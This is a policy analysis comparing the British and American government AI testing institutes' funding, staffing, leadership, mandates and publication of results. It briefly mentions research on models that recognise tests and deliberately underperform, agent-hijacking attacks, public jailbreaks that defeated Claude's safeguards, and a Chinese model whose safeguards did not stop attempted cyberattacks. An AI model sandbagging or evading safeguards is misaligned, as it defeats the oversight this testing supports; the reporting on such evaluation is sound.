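The allowance lets UK AISI pay far more than an ordinary civil service salary without promoting people into management. At the top level, it makes up almost half of total pay. The institute also makes a pension contribution of 28.97% of base salary, excluding the allowance, which comes to about 15% of total pay for its best-paid researchers.

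US law capped most federal salaries at $195,200 in 2025. That is almost the same as UK AISI's top salary, which The New York Times converted to about $195,000. The US government can make exceptions to its cap for critical posts. NIST plans to spend $200,000 per employee in 2027. If benefits add a third to salaries, average pay would be about $150,000, well below the cap.

Neither limit comes close to what AI companies offer. Many UK AISI researchers gave up packages worth several million dollars. Someone leaving a $2 million package for the institute's highest salary would lose about 90% of their pay. Raising 100 salaries by £50,000 each would cost UK AISI about £6 million a year. Its budget could probably cover that, but it would still offer far less than the companies do.

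Giving up company shares can cost a recruit even more than taking a lower salary. Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's chair and an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was approaching $900 billion by May 2026. Hogarth called the decision "expensive" but right. An institute needs a rule against such holdings because a tester who owns shares in a developer could profit from a favorable result, but the people with the most relevant experience often have to give up the most.

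### Short tours and special hiring powers

Both governments try to get around the pay gap by asking researchers to join for a few years. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said that government struggles to recruit, especially the experts needed for testing, who could easily earn more elsewhere. He wanted the center to be able to bring in talented people for "tours of duty". Six months earlier he had told Congress that the center should concentrate on standards. In July he spoke more favorably of model testing, but he did not give a funding figure.

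Some British staff also call their time at UK AISI a "tour of duty". In his 2025 review, Adam Beaumont, then the institute's interim director and a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, described its staff as experts from around the world who had "answered the call". He wrote that the institute had grown during the year. Directors' annual reviews are partly promotional, but the institute did attract people such as Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who chose to lead its red team instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

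Davies would also be eligible for a US government job, but many of his colleagues might not be. UK AISI can consider applicants of any nationality, while US federal agencies generally limit jobs and security clearances to citizens. These limits exclude many of the foreign researchers at American AI companies.

In practice, security vetting limits Britain's openness to foreign specialists. Every recruit to the red team must pass a criminal record check and basic vetting. The institute strongly prefers candidates who are eligible for a counter-terrorism check, and some posts require further clearance. Peter Wallich, formerly a senior adviser at UK AISI, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that slow and restrictive clearance can keep experts who have not lived in the UK for long from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. An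 institute can therefore hire a foreign specialist but be unable to use them on the classified work where they would help most.

Wallich also criticized rigid promotion structures, which frustrate staff, and standard recruitment methods such as anonymous applications and panel scoring. These methods are meant to make hiring fair, but he thought they could hide the unusual experience that a technical team needs. UK AISI tested an exception called "Class Approvals", which speeds up hiring but keeps interviews and oversight. Wallich's account comes from inside the institute, but it doesn't include hiring times to show how much difference the exception made.

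US agencies can borrow staff from universities and nonprofit organizations for up to two years, with a possible two-year extension, but they cannot use this arrangement to borrow people from AI companies. They can also hire some AI specialists through a faster process. These powers helped little in 2025 because President Trump froze most federal civilian hiring from January to October. The freeze is another plausible reason why NIST failed to spend a quarter of its AI money that year.

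### The American staffing record

The center's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump took office. Later that month, Axios and other outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss up to 500 probationary employees across the agency. Probationary employees are usually in their first year or two on the job and have weaker protection against dismissal. The center was founded in late 2023 and nearly everyone there was new, so the plan could have removed much of its staff.

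NIST dismissed some probationary employees in early March, but far fewer than 500. Axios later reported that the center lost many people that year, but it did not give a number or separate dismissals from resignations. The reported plan for dismissals may have caused some of those departures, since a researcher who expects to be fired and has an offer from a company has little reason to wait.

The losses across NIST are also hard to measure. Its shutdown plans list 3,381 employees in 2023 and 3,426 in 2025, but the later figure may not reflect all departures. Federal employees who accepted the government's 2025 resignation offer could stay on the payroll until 30 September without working, so a count made shortly before that date may include people who had already left their laboratories. NIST had also hired for its semiconductor programs since 2023, which may have offset losses elsewhere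 in the total.

In April 2026 Collin Burns became director of CAISI and lost the post four days later. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House asked him to resign after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. His departure is certain, but this explanation comes from press reports.

The Commerce Department replaced him with Chris Fall, a neuroscientist by training who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall had also held senior research posts at the Office of Naval Research and at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. He knew how to manage public science but had no background at an AI company. In April the department said he had the scientific leadership to ensure America led the world in evaluating frontier models, according to Financial Express' *Who is Chris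 Fall?*.

Fall resigned in July, after three months. The department confirmed this but gave no reason. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that one official said the appointment had been temporary from the start. That may be true, but the April announcement gave little hint of it. If the appointment was temporary, the center had no permanent director for most of a summer when the government blocked two Anthropic models and then let them return.

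NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. He had spent several weeks assessing candidates for the permanent post, and Bennet reported that officials expected to name someone "in the coming weeks". Almost 16 weeks later, on 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the post was still vacant and that more staff had left, again without saying how many.

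An acting director can sign contracts and keep tests running. But Raman must also manage the rest of NIST in a year when the president proposed cutting more than half of its budget. Candidates for senior posts cannot know who will manage them in six months, or whether that person will want the same research.

Burns's removal may also make it harder for the center to recruit for years. Only a few companies build frontier models, so people who know these models well have usually worked for one of those companies. If a past job at Anthropic can end an appointment, careful applicants from any developer have to consider whether their former employer might be the next to fall out with the White House. No survey of applicants exists to confirm this effect, and some technical staff who previously worked for developers have stayed. In July 2026, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at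 OpenAI, was still the center's head of AI safety.

### Turnover in London

UK AISI has changed leaders too. Beaumont became interim director in September 2025 and still had that title in May 2026. By the end of November the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Jade Leung, who helped build the institute's research program, stepped back as its full-time chief technology officer at the end of September. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes this to personal circumstances.

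Leung became vice-chair and kept a role advising the government, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. Britain kept some of her expertise, whereas Burns never had time to contribute his to the US center. Nothing suggests that ministers forced out Leung or Beaumont, but the institute lost a full-time technical leader two months after the government announced that the institute would move to another department.

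The reorganization worried members of the House of Lords. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, warned that such a change takes 12 months, which he compared to three generations of frontier models. He asked ministers to ensure that UK AISI could keep its momentum.

Ministers have since given the institute more work. At the end of November Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered its expertise to other countries, and to AI companies that want independent evaluations. The institute must also publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The extra money in the October Budget will help, but researchers writing standards in December will have less time to test models.

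### Comparing what they produce

Public counts of tests show a smaller difference than the budgets do.

| Measure | UK AISI | The US center |
|---|---|---|
| Tests completed | More than 30 models by December 2025 | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| Vulnerabilities credited in OpenAI's system card for GPT 5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable | Several | None |
| Main risks covered | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, safeguards, loss of control, autonomy, influence on people, effects on society | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons |
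| Recent published tests of Chinese models | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro |

The first row does not show that the US center tests more, because the center may evaluate one model several times and its total ends five months later. An evaluation can also be anything from an automated set of questions to weeks of attacks by specialists. Still, more than 40 evaluations is a lot for a center of perhaps 20 to 30 people, which suggests that a small budget limits the depth and range of testing more than the number of tests.

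The wider range of UK AISI's research is easier to attribute to its funding. It can pay people to study questions that don't quickly produce findings about a particular model, such as how chatbots change political opinions. Its persuasion experiments involved more than 76,000 participants and were published in *Science*. It also looks for signs that models recognize a test and behave differently, or deliberately perform badly. A center with three or four people for each subject would have to stop testing new models to do this work.

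System cards are a weaker measure, since developers choose what goes into them and the US center may report weaknesses through classified channels. Still, neither card mentions the center, which is striking because OpenAI and Anthropic have agreements with it.

The Chinese models allow a fairer comparison of the two institutes, because neither needs a developer's permission to test them. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The US center published assessments of the same two models but revealed little about how it evaluates models, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Despite its smaller size, the US center has matched UK AISI's coverage of models that both can obtain freely, though outsiders cannot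 easily compare the quality of their assessments.

### How much of the gap is money?

Funding probably explains most of the difference in staff between UK AISI and the US center, and much of the difference in the range of their work. The funding gap is wider than the staffing gap, so UK AISI may also spend close to twice as much per employee, based on Transformer's figures. The extra money pays for grants, contractors and research with no immediate deadline. The US center could not afford these on $10 million under any director.

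Pay limits explain little of the gap because the two limits are nearly the same. Security clearance slows recruitment in both countries, so it probably matters more for particular tests than for the overall gap. The center has an advantage in classified work because specialists from other US agencies can help. Britain can hire foreigners, which gives it a larger pool of candidates, although Wallich's criticism suggests it wastes part of this advantage.

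Access to models explains some British successes but not the American weakness. In April 2026 UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it released findings six days after the company announced the model. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how leading models are trained, while the institute claims privileged access to developers' approaches. The two accounts may refer to different levels of detail. If access were decisive, the US center should be ahead, because it has agreements with all five major American developers and never faced the block that halted British testing later in the year.

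Leadership and political standing must therefore explain part of what remains, especially the center's small influence. The White House left the center out of Gold Eagle, a program launched in July to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, although the Commerce Department takes part. A permanent director with the president's confidence might have secured the center a place at no extra cost. UK AISI's links to the prime minister's office and the intelligence agencies also make it easier to recruit people who want their results to matter.

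The proposed budget for 2027 could help distinguish between these causes. If the center gets $27 million and fills its 34 new positions, it should be able to test more subjects in greater depth within a year or so. If it gets the money but the positions stay empty, the shortage of applicants or the lack of a permanent director would be a better explanation than the old budget.

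## How changes of government rewrite an institute's mandate

Neither Congress nor Parliament has passed a law defining what its country's testing institute should study. Officials set both mandates by announcement, and later officials can replace them the same way. In 2025 the Trump administration rewrote the American mandate, and Britain's Labour government narrowed the British one. The American changes went further and continued into 2026 under the same president.

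### How a mandate changes without a vote

An executive order directs federal agencies in using powers they already have, and a later president can revoke it in a day. President Biden's order of October 2023 gave NIST tasks on AI. The Commerce Department, rather than the order itself, created the US AISI a few days later to carry out those tasks. President Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office in January 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The institute lost its instructions from the president but kept its funding from Congress and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

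The revocation also ended a requirement that companies give the government safety data on advanced models. The institute could keep testing models because its access to them came from the voluntary agreements.

The new administration published no mandate for the institute for more than four months, though the institute's priorities were already changing. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent the institute's outside research partners a revised agreement that no longer mentioned AI safety or fairness and asked them to reduce "ideological bias" in models. On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the institute's new name, CAISI, and its new mandate in a press statement. He did not have to invite public comment, because the mandate instructs government staff and does not bind companies.

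NIST announced that the center had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and adapted them to Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. A future commerce secretary could replace the mandate immediately but would need the companies' consent to change the agreements.

British ministers can change UK AISI's name, priorities and even host department without legislation, because it is a team inside a government department.

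### What the American texts dropped, kept and added

The US AISI's original job was to do research, evaluate models and write guidelines for other evaluators, according to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*. It also worked on tasks from Biden's order, including guidance on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and watermarking (marking content as AI-generated). More than 200 organizations, including universities, unions and nonprofits, joined a consortium to help.

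The table compares this program with Lutnick's mandate and with the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025.

| Subject | US AISI, 2023–24 | CAISI mandate, June 2025 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Research, evaluations and red-teaming guidance | Evaluations under voluntary agreements, focused on "demonstrable risks" | Evaluations for national security risks |
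| Outside partners | Companies, universities, unions and nonprofits | Mainly industry | Developers and research institutions |
| Social harms | AI-generated content; some attention to bias | No mention | Removal of misinformation and diversity from NIST's risk framework |
| Foreign models | No separate task | Capabilities, adoption, backdoors and foreign influence | Evaluations of Chinese models for propaganda and censorship |
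| Other governments | Cooperation with allied institutes | Opposition to "burdensome" regulation; US dominance of standards | No task specific to CAISI |
| Incidents | No separate task | No mention | Inclusion of AI in incident response |

Under both presidents, the center's core work has been evaluating advanced models, making voluntary agreements with developers and writing guidelines. Lutnick's mandate lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons only as examples of "demonstrable risks", so the center can study other dangers if it can show that they are real.

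The new mandate leaves out AI-generated content, bias and discrimination. The institute's tests and guidelines were voluntary, so it had never been able to limit innovators. Lutnick nonetheless complained that earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

The center also lost less research on bias than the new wording suggests. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*, describes a NIST workshop in November 2023 that prepared for the institute's creation. She asked NIST to address civil society's concerns, such as discrimination, in every working group. NIST did not, and later turned the proposed group on society and technology into one on safety and security. Oduro, who works for Data & Society, a research organization that studies the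 social effects of technology, wanted more of this work. Her account is therefore useful evidence that the work was already weak under Biden.

The largest addition concerns other countries. Three of the six tasks NIST lists for the center involve foreign models, foreign governments or international competition. For example, the center must assess how widely people adopt foreign systems and look for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a system misbehave. Under the Action Plan, it must also evaluate Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. The administration removed one politically sensitive subject, discrimination, and added another, propaganda. There is a security case for studying a rival state's propaganda, but that work differs from measuring whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

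At least one of the plan's tasks led to a publication. Under the plan, NIST and CAISI were to work with industry to include AI in standards and frameworks for incident response. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) presented early work on the subject that May, and CAISI issued guidance on incidents during training and evaluation in the autumn.

### A new name and new managers in 2026

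Renaming CAISI to CAISSI did not change the center's mandate. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 gives "super intelligence" the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence" for now. The center's old opening sentence still appears on a partner page, Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, and differs from the current one only in the center's name and the use of "AI" instead of "SI".

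The order could matter more later because it gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, until late November to propose a new legal definition of super intelligence. If Congress adopted a narrower definition and used it in a law about the center, some models could fall outside its remit.

The reported management changes matter more than the name, but the evidence for them is weaker. In October The Information reported that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to co-manage the center. That would have been around April, when the White House removed Collin Burns as director. According to CNA, the three senior officials due to move to the White House would report to the same two men. The report of the invitation comes from an unnamed Commerce official, and that of the planned move from an unnamed White House official.

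A June Wall Street Journal story, which appeared in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, describes Cairncross's role less favorably. People familiar with the matter said that some officials resented his growing influence over model evaluation and thought Trump's June order had given a new group work that the center was already doing. Both accounts could be true, since Lutnick may have invited Cairncross while others objected. But a Commerce official has a reason to present a loss of control as an invitation.

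Two former officials told the Associated Press about informal reporting to a White House office. The AP did not name the office, so this may or may not be part of the arrangement with Kratsios and Cairncross. An informal reporting line is hard for Congress to oversee because no published document identifies who gives the instructions.

On 4 October, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal policy on AI, and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The other members named in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering office, and the federal personnel agency, and none works for the Commerce Department. The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and how the government should respond, according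 to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. That makes the report due around the beginning of February 2027. It could lead to another mandate for the center, again without a vote.

| Development | Evidence |
|---|---|
| New name, same mandate | Published by NIST |
| Creation of the Super Intelligence Force | Trump's public announcement, quoted by Mint |
| Kratsios and Cairncross as co-managers | One unnamed Commerce official, relayed by CNA |
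| Planned move of three senior officials | One unnamed White House official, relayed by CNA |
| Informal reporting to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials, Associated Press |
| Resentment of Cairncross's influence | Unnamed people, Hindustan Times |

The unnamed sources include people from both sides of the dispute between Commerce and the White House. They agree that the White House has gained influence over the center but disagree about why. Nobody has reported that the White House told the center to change a test or a result.

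### Testing without influence: Mythos and Fable

The restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models show that a center can do its job and still have little effect. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which blocked the models with export controls, but a different part of the department, under Jeffrey Kessler, handles those controls.

Kessler took part in the White House's first discussions about Mythos, according to a Politico report cited by Transformer. The other participants were Cairncross, Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and three White House staff members. Nobody from the center was listed. Its director at the time, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. He had reportedly been briefed on the model's capabilities, and his staff had apparently tested it.

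Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Ryan Baasch, an economic adviser at the White House, pushed for terms that suited the industry. In this account, the people who shaped the decision had authority over policy or access to the president, while the center had only technical knowledge.

The administration's feud with Anthropic does not fully explain the center's marginal role. Transformer reports that the center was equally marginal when the government delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT 5.6. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration and was lobbying for a stronger center. The June order and a national security memo published at about the same time also suggest that the feud is not the full explanation. The memo's section on AI threats names security officials but not the center, the Hindustan Times story noted.

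Transformer's account relies partly on unnamed sources and makes only tentative claims about what the center tested and how much the results mattered. The center may have given advice in classified meetings unknown to reporters. Officials may also have accepted its findings but based their decision on trade or diplomacy. Outsiders cannot check either possibility while the evaluations remain unpublished.

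A government can make a testing center much less important without changing its mandate or budget, by making decisions elsewhere. This is harder for Congress to notice than a budget cut, because the center continues to test models and report how many evaluations it has completed.

### Britain's new government and new name

The British institute had a broad remit at first. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched it in November 2023 to examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the complete loss of human control over AI. The institute's first account of how it evaluated models, in February 2024, included a case study on biased outputs. That May it published results on five models, covering cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous agents, and weaknesses in safeguards.

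Labour's election win in July 2024 did not visibly interrupt the institute's work. The new government kept the institute's name and program. According to the AI Security Institute's list of publications, the institute and the US AISI jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude that autumn and OpenAI's o1 model in December.

Seven months after the election, on 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, by then technology secretary, announced that the institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He also announced a team that would work with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI. Kyle said the institute's work would not change. This seemed inconsistent with the narrower scope but turned out to be largely true.

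Politics in Washington may explain the timing better than politics in London. President Trump had taken office less than four weeks before Kyle's announcement. Three days before it, Britain and the United States had both declined to sign a declaration on inclusive AI at a summit in Paris. British ministers also wanted American AI companies to invest, and "security" was an easier word than "safety" to use with the new administration. However, no document shows that Washington asked for the change, and the institute already worked closely with the intelligence agencies.

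### Did the renamings change the tests?

Tests from before and after each renaming suggest that Britain's mainly changed how the government described the technical work, rather than redirecting the work itself. The evidence for the United States is mixed.

| Institute | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, agents, safeguards; a case study on bias | Cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, agents, safeguards; persuasion, loss of control and criminal misuse |
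| The US center | Cyberattacks, biology, software development, hijacking of agents; published tests of American models | Cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, hijacking of agents; published tests mostly of Chinese models, including their propaganda |

In March 2025, a month after the British renaming, UK AISI published its approach to preventing misuse and loss of control. In April it awarded 20 grants under a program still called "Systemic Safety." The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later presented two years of test results, starting in November 2023, as a single account, which suggests that the renaming did not replace the research program.

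Ministers had dropped bias but kept the study of AI's effects on society. The institute's large experiments on how chatbots change political opinions continued after the renaming. Because political persuasion affects democratic debate, this work was close to free speech, which ministers had said would not be the institute's focus. The loss seems limited to discriminatory outputs, which UK AISI no longer presents as a subject for its evaluations.

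The American center also continued earlier work. In January 2025, before Trump took office, the US AISI published research on agent hijacking, and that autumn the renamed center tried the same attack on DeepSeek's models. The center continued to study American products too. CyberScoop reported that it examined OpenAI's models with UK AISI for cyber and chemical-biological risks and then helped test the company's agents. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes both institutes' voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI after the two renamings.

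However, the center's published work did change. The US AISI's two best-known evaluations tested American models, Claude and o1, before release. CAISI's most prominent publications covered Chinese models that anyone could obtain. In its DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI compared prices and downloads as well as risks, and reported that the Chinese models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The US AISI had published nothing similar to these measurements, which follow directly from Lutnick's mandate and the Action Plan.

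The new mandate explains only part of CAISI's attention to China. DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that surprised American companies, and any competent testing institute would have looked at it and its successors. UK AISI has no instruction to track American competition with China, yet it also tests Chinese models. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly examined the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading American models, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). What CAISI measured, such as propaganda and price, is therefore better evidence of political direction than the fact that it tested Chinese models.

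The center's other new projects also follow the administration's priorities. For example, NIST has announced an agreement under which the center helps evaluate AI that federal agencies may buy. This work is useful, but such a small center has to take the time from other work. There is no public record of how its staff divide their time between testing for dangerous capabilities and these newer tasks, so it is not known how much time the original work has lost.

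### The case for closeness to the White House

A testing center needs people in power to read its results. If the White House makes the decisions on frontier models, a center that reports only to NIST will often hear about them too late. The White House official made a similar argument in blaming poor coordination for the planned move of three senior staff. Transformer reported that the center was expected to play a "crucial" role in the new voluntary testing standards.

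Britain provides the best evidence for this argument. Jade Leung advised the prime minister on AI while she was UK AISI's chief technology officer. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulation, and Transformer judged it more influential within government than its American counterpart. This closeness has not stopped it from publishing results. But Leung's position gave technical staff a way to advise the prime minister, whereas the American arrangement would let White House officials manage technical staff, making it easier to give them instructions as well as hear their advice.

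There is less evidence that closeness brings money. If the Commerce official's account is right, Kratsios had been helping to manage the center for about three months when he spoke in favor of more resources in July 2026. But NIST had already asked Congress for the $27 million in April, and agencies prepare their requests months in advance, so the new arrangement probably did not lead to that request.

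Some members of both parties in Congress also favored more funding for the center, independently of the White House. At the committee meeting on his bill, Representative Jay Obernolte proposed raising the center's authorized funding from $20 million to $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported it, according to FedScoop. Transformer's sources instead attributed the lower figure to a House rule that capped it at $20 million.

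The record since April is discouraging. While Kratsios and Cairncross reportedly co-managed the center, the White House stopped the center's public reports, and the administration made major decisions on models with little input from it. White House officials also told the center to remove an announcement about its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to the Hindustan Times story. Supporters could answer that the arrangement was only partial and that moving the three officials is meant to correct this. The next dispute over a dangerous model would be a fair test of that claim.

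OpenAI's support for a strong center also calls for some caution. Developers may prefer a civilian tester they know to security agencies that could delay their products, a concern analysts raised in the same story. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center had a different worry about the security agencies, telling the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter favors secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

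The center's role could shrink even if it gains access to the president. The White House accord of September 2026 asks developers to hire outside auditors for their safety controls. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked the Associated Press what government testing is for if companies are also encouraged to choose their own evaluators. Lutnick's mandate makes the center the industry's main contact for testing but does not require companies to use the center instead of a private firm.

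## Who decides whether test results are published

No law requires either institute to publish its test results. Testers draft the findings, and then developers, security officials and politicians can each keep some or all of them from the public. UK AISI publishes regularly, including results that embarrass developers. The US center published less even before June 2026, when administration officials reportedly told it to stop releasing model assessments.

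### From the test team to the public

The people who ran the test write the first draft of the results. If a developer provided the model privately, the institute normally shows the developer the findings before publishing them, so that it can correct errors, fix weaknesses before attackers learn of them, and point out trade secrets. The developer can also argue for gentler wording at this stage. Developers have much less influence over reports on models that anyone can download.

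Security reviewers then look for details that would help an attacker. They can usually keep an attack's success rate and remove the prompt that achieved it. Some American tests take place in classified settings, and staff cannot release those results until an authorized official declassifies them. A 2009 executive order forbids officials from classifying information to spare an agency embarrassment, but people without a clearance cannot check whether officials obey it.

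Political clearance is usually the last step before publication. Commerce Department officials and British ministers can hold back a report without changing its results. A delay can be almost as effective as blocking publication, because interest in a model fades once its successor appears.

A finding approved for publication can appear in the institute's own report or in the developer's system card. If the institute privately warns a company about a weakness and the company fixes it without mentioning it in the card, the public may never hear of it. Users still get a safer product, but outsiders have no evidence that the institute contributed to it.

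### What the rules promise

In its February 2024 account of how it evaluates models, UK AISI said it would publish selected results and withhold proprietary, sensitive and national security information. This lets the institute, and the ministers who oversee it, choose which results to release.

The American promises are just as loose. The AI Action Plan calls for the center to publish its evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate", a phrase that Representative Ro Khanna (2026) quoted in a letter to the Commerce Department. For frontier models in general, the closest thing to a promise is the set of yearly targets for evaluation reports in NIST's budget request, but the center can miss them without breaking any law.

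Freedom of information laws in both countries let anyone request existing records, but they do not require an institute to write or publish a report. Both laws have exemptions for national security and confidential business information. The British law also exempts information from the intelligence agencies, with which UK AISI works closely.

American law lets an agency keep commercially sensitive results confidential for up to five years if they come from a cooperative research and development agreement. NIST lists such an agreement between the center and OpenMined, a nonprofit. If the center's agreements with the major developers take the same form, a request for test results could fail even years after the test.

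### The American record since 2024

The table lists the US center's main publications on how particular models performed.

| Date | Subject | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with UK AISI | Publicly available jailbreaks defeated the model's safeguards in most cases |
| 18 December 2024 | OpenAI's o1, with UK AISI | The model solved cryptography problems that earlier models had failed |
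| January 2025 | Hijacking of agents built on Claude | New attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81% |
| 30 September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | They were less capable and much easier to misuse than American models |
| November 2025 (date of the test) | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | It was the most capable Chinese model at release but trailed the American leaders |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | How the model compared with American ones |
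| By late July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | How another leading Chinese model performed |
| 23 July 2026, updated 12 August | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with UK AISI | It was well behind the leading American models at cyberattacks |

The two joint tests of 2024 took place before the models' release, but the results came out about four weeks after release for Claude and two weeks after for o1, so customers could not use them to decide whether to adopt the models on the first day. Still, the reports show that an institute can test an American company's unreleased model under a voluntary agreement, then publish an unflattering result and name the company.

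Every model in the table assessed from September 2025 onward is Chinese. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covers cyber skills, software engineering, science and mathematics, and presents the model's release as a sign of growing depth in China's AI sector. That news was useful to American officials but somewhat uncomfortable. Still, the center's overall message, that Chinese models were improving but American ones still led, fitted the administration's policy well.

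### The removed web page and the June halt

The first known intervention concerned an announcement rather than a test result. In May 2026 the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, the section of its website on the center's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, Transformer reported. People familiar with the matter attributed the removal to White House officials, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story carried by the *Hindustan Times*. News outlets had already covered the agreements, so the removal concealed little, but it showed that the White House was willing to overrule the center on a routine notice.

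The same story, dated 9 June, reported that national cyber director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told the center to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out the president's order of 2 June. The center kept testing models and sharing its work with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction and said only that the entire administration was working closely together.

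No official has published the instruction, so its exact terms are unknown. It cannot have been a complete ban, because the center and UK AISI released their assessment of Kimi K3 six weeks later. The center's report on GLM-5.2, released by late July, may also have followed the halt. The last assessment known to predate the halt is that of DeepSeek V4 Pro, dated 1 May.

The Kimi K3 assessment appeared a week after the model's launch. In a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, the model completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that powers Google's Chrome browser, it never gained full control, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. NIST reported that the model's safeguards did not stop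 it from attempting any of these attacks.

The administration allowed the publication of a report on a Chinese model that warned about the model and confirmed the American lead. One case is too few to establish a rule. The administration may have a policy of withholding results on American models, or it may have made an exception for urgent findings about a model that anyone would soon be able to download.

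The center has kept publishing other kinds of work. On 24 November it released a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help that an AI model gives someone attempting a task, for comment until 22 February (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). This guide and the center's earlier NIST guidance on incidents help other evaluators, but they do not show how any company's model performed. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) was therefore too broad in saying in November that the center had stopped publishing research, though no new model assessment since Kimi K3 is publicly known.

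### What Congress has asked

On 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) of North Carolina wrote to Cairncross and science adviser Michael Kratsios about the reported halt. His letter predates the questions from Congress that the Associated Press dated to August. Budd wrote as an ally, setting no deadline and making no accusation. He praised the center's public comparisons of Chinese and American models and asked the two men to let it publish research "to the extent possible". He also supported a role for the National Security Agency (NSA), working alongside the center.

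Five Senate Democrats wrote on 3 August about similar secrecy around limits on access to AI models. The government had restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models, and OpenAI had limited the release of GPT 5.6 after talks with the government. The senators asked for an unclassified explanation of the policy within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They argued that an unpredictable "black-box" process would push customers toward Chinese models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

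Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked about the center more directly on 13 August, when he called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify the departures of two directors, the removal of the web page and the halt in publication. He also asked whether the center would test future Chinese models for propaganda, citing press reports that its latest evaluations no longer included those results. He set a deadline of 1 September.

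The complaint about propaganda has some support. The 2025 DeepSeek report measured how often the models repeated misleading party narratives, while the Kimi K3 assessment covers only cyberattacks. But the testers called that assessment preliminary and said the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. Their partner, UK AISI, has no instruction to look for Chinese propaganda. Practical reasons could explain the omission, but they would not explain why results were missing from other evaluations.

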